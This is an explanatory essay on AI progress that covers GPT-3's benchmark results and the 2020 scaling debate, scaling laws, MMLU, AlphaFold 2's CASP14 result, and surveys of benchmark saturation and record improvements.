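GPT-3 has nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same amount of text to measure the effect of size alone.

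### GPT-3's scores

| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% (a language model, not specially trained) |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% (fine-tuned, with documents to search) |
| SuperGLUE | eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 (fine-tuned) |
| Addition, two digits | give the exact sum | 100% | none reported |
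| Addition, three digits | give the exact sum | 80.4% | none reported |
| Addition, four digits | give the exact sum | 25.5% | none reported |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive of these. The system that GPT-3 beat was trained on the task and could search 21 million documents. The best fine-tuned system without access to documents scored 60.5%. On two other sets of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 4 and 15 points below the fine-tuned systems. On DROP, which requires reasoning with numbers in a paragraph, it scored 36.5 against a record of 89.1.

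GPT-3's SuperGLUE score also hides large differences between tasks. The model came within three points of the record on picking the likelier cause or effect of an event, but scored 49.4% on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where random guessing would score 50%. Brown and colleagues noticed that it did badly on several tasks comparing two sentences. They suggested that reading only left to right might be part of the reason, since BERT-style models can use the text on both sides of a word.

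The next table gives few-shot scores for six of the eight model sizes. The SuperGLUE scores come from the development examples, so the last one differs slightly from the test score above.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.0% | 7.0% | 50.2 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 57.0% | 32.1% | 60.0 | 4.5% | 0.6% |
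| 2.7 billion | 78.1% | 42.3% | 64.3 | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 79.1% | 51.6% | 63.6 | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 81.3% | 57.5% | 66.9 | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 86.4% | 71.2% | 73.2 | 100% | 80.4% |

Another group of researchers had already pointed out that doubling model size had raised the record on LAMBADA by only 1.5 points, and concluded that further growth by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat that record by eight points even without examples in the prompt. Its 18-point lead in the first table came from the prompt as well as the model's size. Nothing in a LAMBADA passage indicates that the answer must be the last word of the sentence, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt solve this problem, and with them a model of 2.7 billion parameters beat the old record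 holder, which had 17 billion. The same examples cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0%, so a model had to be fairly large to benefit from them.

GPT-3 might also have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI had tried to remove test material from the training text, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. LAMBADA was among the affected tests, but GPT-3's accuracy on the passages that were definitely new was within half a point of its accuracy on the whole test. The researchers also searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems they had used and found 17. GPT-3's wrong answers in arithmetic often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was trying to calculate the answers rather than recalling them.

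### The case that the paper was disappointing

nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had written a good deal about GPT-2, responded within days with the post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. It called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In his view, GPT-2 had shown people what very large language models could do, and after that another increase in size was no fundamental advance. He thought the paper concentrated on benchmark scores that were mostly unimpressive, and neglected more interesting questions.

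One of those questions was whether GPT-3 really learned from its prompt. On SuperGLUE, the first example helped, but he saw little further improvement as the number of examples rose to 32. The arithmetic tests puzzled him too, because the prompts contained 50 solved problems. If GPT-3 had already learned arithmetic from its training text, the examples could only show it which task to do, and one or two should have been enough.

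The scores only partly fit this. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 got 34.2% right with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with 50. The first example produced most of the gain, but the other 49 added about 15 points, and neither nostalgebraist's explanation nor the paper's accounts for that further gain. An artificial task gives better evidence of learning from the prompt. When the researchers inserted random symbols between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the original word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100.

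He was most interested in an experiment that the paper treated as minor. The researchers defined an invented word, such as "farduddle", and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. It produced plausible sentences every time, but the researchers printed only a handful and never measured a success rate. Such tasks had been difficult for earlier language models, and developmental linguists use similar ones to study children.

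In the comments, nostalgebraist explained why he also doubted that few-shot prompting would be useful. In his own work, a few days spent preparing training data gave better results than anything he could do without it. On many tests, few-shot scores had nearly stopped rising with model size by 175 billion parameters, and were still well below the fine-tuned record. A commenter replied that scores on several other tests were flat for small models and then rose suddenly, so the scores that had levelled off might rise again. But nostalgebraist thought those sudden rises looked like noise.

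RTE, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, has only 277 development examples, which gives a standard error of about three points, so most of the ups and downs among the smaller models are noise. BoolQ, another SuperGLUE task, has 3,270 examples and a standard error of less than one point. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 70.3%, 70.0% and 70.2% on it, and GPT-3 scored 77.5%. That rise is too large to be explained by which questions happened to be chosen, although different examples in the prompts might have changed it.

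### Gary Marcus's tests

Marcus had a more basic objection. After GPT-2, he had written that the massive resources behind it were a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* quotes this verdict to dispute it. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, repeated the criticism in August 2020 in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They argued that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had no idea what it was talking about. In one of their tests, a person accidentally pours a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

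Marcus and Davis published the results of all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them, most at two settings. A benchmark score cannot reveal failures like the grape juice story. But Marcus and Davis had chosen problems they expected to be hard, and they acknowledged that these were not a representative sample, as nostalgebraist pointed out in a reply. The tests therefore show that GPT-3 could fail at common sense, but not how often it did. Nostalgebraist also thought that some of the supposed failures were reasonable ways to continue a story. A model that has learned to continue texts of every kind may give a strange ending to a prompt that reads like the opening of a strange story.

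One user also gave GPT-3 prompts that Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's lack of common sense, and reported that it handled all of them well. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus quotes an opponent's summary of the pattern: critics name tasks that require true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Moving to harder tasks can be fair, and SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in the same way. But each replacement is also evidence of progress on the previous tasks.

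### The case for scale

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, is the best-known argument against a plateau. He had expected gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters, and several large models before GPT-3 had seemed to confirm this. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many parameters, and performance was still improving at the predicted rate. He was even more impressed that it could pick up tasks from a prompt, although nobody had designed it to. He concluded that simple networks acquire new abilities given enough data and computation, and that much larger models were affordable and worth building.

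He thought the advance was "largely missed by the standard NLP benchmarks" (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text). No one would expect GPT-3's poems, parodies and mostly working programming tutorials from its scores on tests such as LAMBADA. He suggested that researchers look for a way to measure this flexibility. He also thought the scores understated what GPT-3 could do, because some of the prompts were bad and dividing text into tokens made arithmetic harder.

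Brown and colleagues did include one experiment of the kind he wanted. They gave their models the headlines of 25 news articles and had them write short articles to match. About 80 Americans per model judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. Participants were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. With a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time, so most were paying attention. GPT-3's articles could still contain factual errors, which readers had no easy way to spot.

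Gwern's selected samples are weaker evidence than this experiment, because a reader can't tell how many bad ones he threw away. But a leaderboard for fine-tuned systems could not have detected the main change, because it ranks models by their final score, regardless of how many examples of the task they needed. By that standard, GPT-3 was a mediocre entry on SuperGLUE, even though it needed only a few hundred examples to match a system fine-tuned on 125,000.

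### The scaling laws

Gwern's confidence relied on a result from January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many Transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For the number of parameters $N$,

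$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}.$$

The laws for data and computation have the same form but different constants.

| Tenfold increase in | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| training text | 0.095 | 20% |
| computation | 0.050 | 11% |

For example, GPT-3 has 13.5 times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter model, so the law predicts that the loss will be multiplied by $13.5^{-0.076}$, or 0.82, falling from 1.96 to 1.60. A loss of 1.96 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 14% ($e^{-1.96}$), and a loss of 1.60 to 20%.

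These are steeply diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, which is 0.12 at GPT-2's size but only 0.08 at GPT-3's. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation ($2^{1/0.050}$), whereas halving the error rate on ImageNet took about 512 times as much by the single-pass estimate. Judging by the loss alone, one could have made a stronger case for a plateau in language than in vision.

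GPT-3 extended the trend in computation by two more orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the scaling law. But the law is a fitted curve, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem, because the slope can change between experiments. The formula also implies that the loss will eventually approach zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later studies therefore usually add a constant for the loss that no model can remove. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), this also improves the fit.

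### How a smooth curve can hide new abilities

Between the versions of GPT-3 with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the predicted loss falls by only 18%, yet accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%. This is partly because an answer counts only if every digit is right. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each digit right, so a small improvement on each digit can produce a much larger one in the score.

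If a three-digit sum takes three independent steps, each with the same probability $p$ of success, the score is $p^3$. The scores of the three largest models, 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%, then correspond to success rates per step of 21%, 44% and 93%. The success rate per step roughly doubles from each model to the next, while the score rises more than ninefold. An ability can therefore improve for a long time before the improvement shows up on a test that requires exact answers.

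The loss is also an average over every kind of text. If one token in 100,000 belonged to a sum, and the loss on those tokens fell from 2 to 0, the average would fall by 0.00002. A model could learn to add perfectly without visibly bending the loss curve. Gwern suggests that a small network can improve its predictions by memorising common sums, but that the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so with enough training a general method of addition predicts them better. This is a conjecture, and GPT-3 got 25.5% of four-digit sums right, so its method was probably far from general.

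The uneven spacing of the model sizes also exaggerates some of the jumps. Most of the eight models are two to three times as large as the one before, but GPT-3 is 13 times as large as the next largest. The rise on BoolQ or three-digit addition might look gradual if there were models of 30 and 80 billion parameters in between. The jump on two-digit addition is harder to explain this way, because accuracy rose from 12% to 56% when the model only doubled in size.

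No one could have used the scaling law to predict which abilities would appear, or when. The law predicts average loss, but few-shot scores on particular tasks followed much less regular curves, as nostalgebraist objected at the time.

### MMLU

In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and others released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test that could be used to check both sides' claims. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, with four options each. Models tested few-shot see five solved questions from the subject before answering a new one.

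GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing. The version with 13 billion parameters averaged 26.0%, so nearly all of the improvement over guessing came with the last increase in size. Hogarth and Benaich describe the results as lopsided, ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Each of these subjects has only 100 test questions, so the margin of error is about nine points either way, but the gap between the two scores is far larger. GPT-3's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, with the averages for a subject differing by up to 24 points.

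This supports both Gwern's claim that scale had produced something new and the critics' claim that GPT-3's knowledge had many gaps. The same paper also gives some support to nostalgebraist's side, because UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other sets of questions, averaged 48.9% and beat GPT-3, which was 16 times its size.

The scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Model | MMLU average |
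|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 92% |

Testing methods vary. Gemini Ultra's score relied on generating 32 answers to each question and combining them, and the model scored 83.7% with ordinary few-shot prompting. The questions are also online, so later models may have seen some of them in training. Even so, the error rate fell sevenfold in four years, from 56% to about 8%. By comparison, CIFAR-10's record error rate fell by a factor of 5.8 between 2011 and 2015, one of its fastest periods.

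MMLU was saturated by the end of 2024. Its makers had estimated that experts answering questions in their own fields would score about 89.8%, and a 2024 review, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of the questions contained errors. A model scoring 92% therefore had almost no room to improve, and leading developers moved to harder tests.

More training data also contributed to the rise. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and used about the same amount of computation, but trained on more than four times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending extra computation mainly on larger models, and Chinchilla's results showed that this was a mistake. Performance kept improving with computation, but developers had been using too much of it on model size and too little on data.

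### What the two sides predicted

Some of the critics' doubts did not last long. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (February 2021) reported on a discussion of GPT-3 in which participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale. Several expected even larger models to be better few-shot learners. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) says disappointment was the consensus when the GPT-3 paper appeared, and that within months researchers were calling its results obvious. But Gwern took part in the argument, and the replies to nostalgebraist's post show that many readers disagreed with it from the start.

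nostalgebraist had predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting. When OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through prompts, the release "blindsided" him, as he wrote in a later review of his post. He still stood by most of his criticism, but withdrew the remark that this was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable in 2020. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he complained that nearly everyone was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

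By late 2026, more than a billion people used AI, and most of them gave it instructions in ordinary language. They rarely had to supply solved examples, because developers had already fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. So he was wrong about how people would use language models but right that fine-tuning would remain important.

Marcus's broader forecast, that language models were a dead end and researchers would have to start again with a different approach, did worse. Language models have since learned to write software, and by early December 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since chatbots still give confident wrong answers.

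Gwern was right that the gains would continue well beyond GPT-3, and he suggested in a 2022 essay that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement. He was wrong to expect that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly, because the success of ChatGPT later in 2022 pushed them into doing so. He had also predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by images altered to deceive them, but noted in 2025 that nobody had shown this.

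These outcomes don't settle whether scale alone was enough, because developers later added human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and images. Brown and colleagues had suggested all three because they expected pure next-word prediction to reach its limits.

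## AlphaFold 2 and the 2020 protein-folding test

When the AI Index asked experts for the most impressive AI advance of 2020, they named GPT-3 and AlphaFold far more often than any other systems. AlphaFold is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its second version, AlphaFold 2, finished far ahead of every rival in a blind contest whose results came out on 30 November 2020. Progress in that contest had been slow for more than a decade.

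### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), biologists had about 180 million sequences by then but only about 170,000 shapes. In theory the sequence fully determines the shape, so researchers had spent 50 years trying to calculate the shape from the sequence.

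In the early 1990s, several methods seemed to be bringing rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes may have come from "predicting" structures that the researchers already knew. In 1994, a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to prevent this.

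Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), who include CASP's organisers, describe the rules in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*. Every two years, laboratories supply proteins whose structures they have just determined, or soon will, but have not published. Entrants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to send in their predictions. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing who made them. Entrants can't tune their methods to the answers, because the structures are unpublished and each round uses new proteins. In 2020, 97 research groups took part, and the assessors scored shape predictions on 96 proteins or parts of proteins.

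The main score is the global distance test (GDT). Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible and measure how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. Let $P_d$ be the percentage of these atoms that are within $d$ ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom). Then

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

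A prediction with 50% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8 scores 77.5. A score of about 20 is little better than random. A score of about 50 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 80 means most of the details are too. Moult informally treats 90 as matching experiment, while Lupas and colleagues set that level at 95. Nobody expects a score of 100, because laboratory structures also contain errors.

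### The flat years and the two jumps

The best median score across all targets rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002 and then stagnated, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. The hardest targets are proteins that resemble no known structure, so entrants have no template to work from. The table shows the winning team's median score on these targets and the accuracy of predicted contacts, which CASP also tracked.

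| Year | Winning median on the hardest targets | Accuracy of predicted contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | little overall change | about 20% |
| 2016 | around 40 | just under 50% |
| 2018 | under 60 | around 70% |
| 2020 | 87.0 | no further improvement |

The scores come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) and the contact figures from Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The AI Index charts the medians back to 2006 but doesn't print the values, so the first entry relies on Lupas and colleagues, who write that progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016. There were exceptions, such as a 2014 entrant that CASP's Prediction Center reports modelled a new protein of 256 amino acids with unprecedented accuracy for that size.

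A contact is a pair of amino acids that touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. When one of them mutates, a matching mutation in the other can preserve the fit. Positions that tend to mutate together across related proteins therefore probably touch. In 1994, researchers proposed using this pattern to predict contacts, but for years they analyzed one pair of positions at a time and could not separate direct links from indirect ones. From about 2010, they used statistical methods to analyze all pairs at once, and in 2016 the accuracy of contact prediction rose sharply. It was still too low to have much effect on the predicted shapes.

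Deep learning raised it further in 2018, and the predicted shapes improved too. On the hard targets, the score of the best models from any team rose from about 40 to over 60. The first AlphaFold won that year's contest, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets, and other groups beat it on only four. Its developers, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Both error figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each structure.

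Errors in the official answers may account for some of the remaining gap, as they did on ImageNet. The hardest targets tended to have the poorest laboratory data. For one of them, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the laboratory's structure did.

### Whether the jump was real

AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, reports that the organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few contests. The difficulty matters because CASP uses new proteins each time, and easier ones could raise scores. The other teams faced the same proteins, and on the hardest ones the second-best models usually scored below 60.

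At a meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew the winner only as group 427, one of them said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated somehow. One target was a membrane protein from Lupas's laboratory, which had failed for almost a decade to work out the structure from its X-ray data, so nobody could have known the answer. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80 and was good enough to solve the structure from the old data. The next best models scored about 55 and were little help.

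AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had released after the cut-off for its training data and that had no close relatives in that data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, higher than in the contest, partly because the test used whole chains, so mistakes in how the sections fit together also counted.

AlQuraishi, who had built a structure-prediction network, had not expected such a result so soon. After the 2018 contest, he predicted a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022 and thought scores above 90 on most targets would take until the late 2020s.

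### What AlphaFold 2 changed

The first AlphaFold worked in stages. It started from an alignment, a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins, and reduced this to statistics about pairs of positions. A convolutional network, the kind then standard in image recognition, turned the statistics into predicted distances, and a separate procedure looked for a shape that fitted them. One weakness of this approach is that the predicted distances can contradict each other. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart:

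$$d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}.$$

AlphaFold 2 replaced the convolutions with attention, which BERT and GPT-3 also use. It keeps the full alignment alongside a table of amino-acid pairs, and 48 successive blocks of the network pass information between the two. When a block updates the entry for amino acids A and C, it also uses the entries that link each of them to a third, B, which pushes the table towards distances that can exist in three dimensions. The last part of the network produces the atoms' coordinates, so training can adjust every stage to improve the final shape. The network then feeds its output back in several times to refine it.

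Two of AlphaFold 2's training techniques came from fields covered by the plateau debate. The developers hid parts of the input and trained the network to fill them in, as in BERT's training. They also adapted a technique from Noisy Student, the ImageNet record holder of 2019. They used one network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these together with real structures. This second technique considerably improved accuracy.

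Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, a much smaller run than Noisy Student's. A huge training run therefore can't explain the jump, although these figures leave out the experiments before the final run.

### Tests with parts removed

Jumper and colleagues tested versions of the network that each lacked some component to find out where its accuracy came from. On 87 targets from the contest and 2,261 other recent structures, they found that many components contributed. For example, the network has two mechanisms for the triangle updates. Versions with only one of them still produced highly accurate structures, but having both was better. Feeding the network's output back into it also improved accuracy markedly.

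Other parts made little difference to accuracy. A final physics-based step corrected impossible bonds but did not raise the score. In the contest, the developers also ran much of the network several times with different random choices and combined the results. They later found that this made predictions eight times slower and hardly more accurate.

DeepMind's researchers also reran the contest proteins without some of the databases that supply related sequences. Removing one large database lowered the average score by 0.4 points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1, so each could largely make up for the loss of the other. The network's components may also compensate for one another, so a small drop from removing one doesn't prove that it was unimportant. The effect also varied widely between proteins. Most scores barely changed, but a few moved by more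 than 20 points.

### Objections

Unlike the benchmarks that most people in the plateau debate had in mind, protein structure prediction went through most of its flat years before deep learning had much influence on the field. Those years mainly show that older methods had stopped improving, so they are weak evidence about whether a field that already relies on deep learning, such as image classification, can expect another jump. The step from 2018 to 2020 is better evidence, because leading teams were already using deep learning in 2018 and a new network design then added at least 27 points on the hardest targets, more than the previous contest's gain.

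Other parts of the 2020 contest showed little progress. Predictions of complexes of several proteins improved only slightly. In refinement, where entrants try to improve someone else's model, only four methods made the models better on average. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that refinement may be improving in ways this category doesn't show, because teams now refine their original predictions and leave less for a separate step to correct.

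Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 combined known ideas with a great deal of engineering. There is a lot of truth in this. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that it built on decades of laboratory work and on earlier statistical approaches. Attention came from language processing, and AlQuraishi had already built a network that predicted structure directly from sequence, although it did not match the best methods. But the parts of AlphaFold 2's network that handle triangles and three-dimensional geometry were new, and the objection concerns who deserves credit, which has no bearing on how accurate the predictions are.

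AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had collected over decades. Few scientific problems have a comparable public archive, so its success may not carry over to other fields. But every other team had access to the same archive. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but split among competing groups. By the time of their 2021 overview, David Baker's group had reported similar accuracy with its own deep learning method.

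AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, but it doesn't explain how the protein folds or cover how its shape changes when it meets other molecules. It also needs related sequences, and its accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 of them. Lupas and colleagues conclude that it started a new approach to the folding problem but did not finish solving it. This is a fair reply to headlines that called protein folding solved, but it doesn't make AlphaFold 2's improvement at CASP any smaller, because CASP had scored predicted shapes since 1994.

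### Reading a flat curve

In 2016, after more than a decade of slow progress, the winning median score on the hardest targets was around 40, although the laboratory data allowed scores of about 90. Scores still had room to improve, but good methods were lacking. By contrast, the best ImageNet models in 2020 had already reached the accuracy that the labels allowed. Progress on the two benchmarks could look equally flat on a chart, so distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of the highest achievable score.

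Room for improvement doesn't mean that a jump is coming, though. Anyone who expected one in 2002 would have waited 16 years, and AlQuraishi's forecast was off by about eight years even after he had seen the first jump. Contact prediction gave some warning, because its accuracy more than doubled two years before the predicted shapes improved sharply. Search had a similar reversal when BERT arrived, with even less warning.

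The CASP curve has since flattened again. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no obvious progress on single proteins between the 2022 and 2024 contests. The best average score on a stricter version of GDT rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but the targets had probably become easier, because ColabFold, a program based on AlphaFold 2, rose from 64.7 to 72.2 despite hardly changing between the contests. There is much less room for improvement this time, because AlphaFold 2 had already matched experiment on about two-thirds of the targets in 2020.

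## How to tell a real gain from tuning

The retested fields and protein folding are not a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often scores flatten or jump in general. That requires surveys of many benchmarks.

### How common flat scores are

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that listed published scores. About half had results from fewer than three dates. The researchers kept the 1,079 curves of record scores over time that had at least five entries spanning at least a year, and used a program to group them by shape. Some benchmarks had several curves because they used several measures.

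| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

Their example of steady growth is ImageNet, the benchmark that the LessWrong commenter of 2020 thought had reached a cap.

A curve can go flat because methods have stopped improving, because researchers have lost interest or because the benchmark has reached its ceiling. Its shape doesn't show which. For their charts, Ott and colleagues expressed each new record as a share of the total gain so far,

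$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A},$$

where $R_i$ is the new record, $A$ the first result and $M$ the latest one. Records of 60%, 70%, 78% and 80% give shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Records of 20%, 30%, 38% and 40% give the same shares, although the second benchmark probably has far more room left.

Which group a curve falls into also depends on when the data end. The protein-structure scores would have counted as flat in 2014 and as a jump in 2020. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 241 had already ended it with a jump, and some of the other 378 may have done so since.

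In the survey, the number of benchmarks with new results grew from 2013 onward, but growth slowed after 2018 and nearly stopped in 2020, especially in language. Even so, more benchmarks were active in 2020 than in any other year (432 in language and 1,100 in vision). The largest gains in language clustered in 2018 and 2019. All these counts are rough, because Ott and colleagues estimate that the website listed only about a third of record-setting papers, and that estimate comes from a sample containing just 14 such papers.

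### A definition of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, LAMBADA and MMLU. Most had appeared in at least five reports by language-model developers since 2022. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are too close to tell apart and their scores are near the highest attainable. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better model could still pull ahead. The definition of saturation doesn't use human scores.

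To measure how close the top models are, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ on a test of $n$ items and calculate

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 if the five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The researchers treat 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

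The way the formula handles test size affects how we should read "nearly half". It divides by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to keep test size from dominating the result, but it makes the noise look much larger than it is. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 items. Their formula gives $S = 0.82$, which is high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and $S$ is practically zero.

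The formula also doesn't check the second condition. The researchers had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best score to date. Five models that all score 40% on a hard test can therefore produce a high $S$. The study shows that the leading models had similar scores on nearly half of these benchmarks, but by the study's own definition, some of those benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

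Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Benchmarks with larger test sets had lower values of $S$, though this is partly a result of how $S$ is calculated. Keeping the test answers secret made no visible difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

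### Why new records get smaller

Even in a healthy field, each new record tends to be a smaller improvement than the last. Erdil and Sevilla (*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, 2023) first studied this in speedrunning, where people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They then gathered 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks and fitted a curve to the 254 benchmarks with enough records.

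They converted each error rate $e$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{e}{1-e}$, and found that the typical size of the $t$-th improvement was

$$\Delta_t = e^{\alpha}\, t^{\beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx -1.55, \quad \beta \approx -0.57.$$

On a benchmark that starts with an error rate of 30%, the typical first improvement lowers it to 25.7%, a gain of 4.3 points. The typical tenth improvement lowers it from 14.5% to 13.8%, a gain of 0.7 points. Gains of less than a point are therefore normal on a benchmark with a long history, and people who cited them in 2020 as evidence of a plateau needed to show that the gains were smaller than this pattern predicts. The pattern also predicts new improvements reasonably well. In a test that held back each benchmark's latest improvement, its predictions were off by 10.6% on average, compared with 16.9% for always predicting no improvement.

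Erdil and Sevilla also suggest that most of the benchmarks were far from saturation, because improvements shrank too slowly for the error rates to be approaching a floor above zero. This is less convincing because their curve measures progress by the number of records rather than by time, so it would not show that a benchmark had gone three years without a new record.

By one estimate, at most about one improvement in 50 is ten times the size of recent ones. That is consistent with another survey's finding that 22% of curves contain a jump, because a jump can be spread over several records even if none of them is that large.

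### One scale for many tests

If every benchmark has a ceiling, measuring progress over many years requires joining several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and predicts the score as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

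A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores. Many sets of values would fit equally well, since adding 1 to every $C$ and $D$ leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

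Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 2:

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
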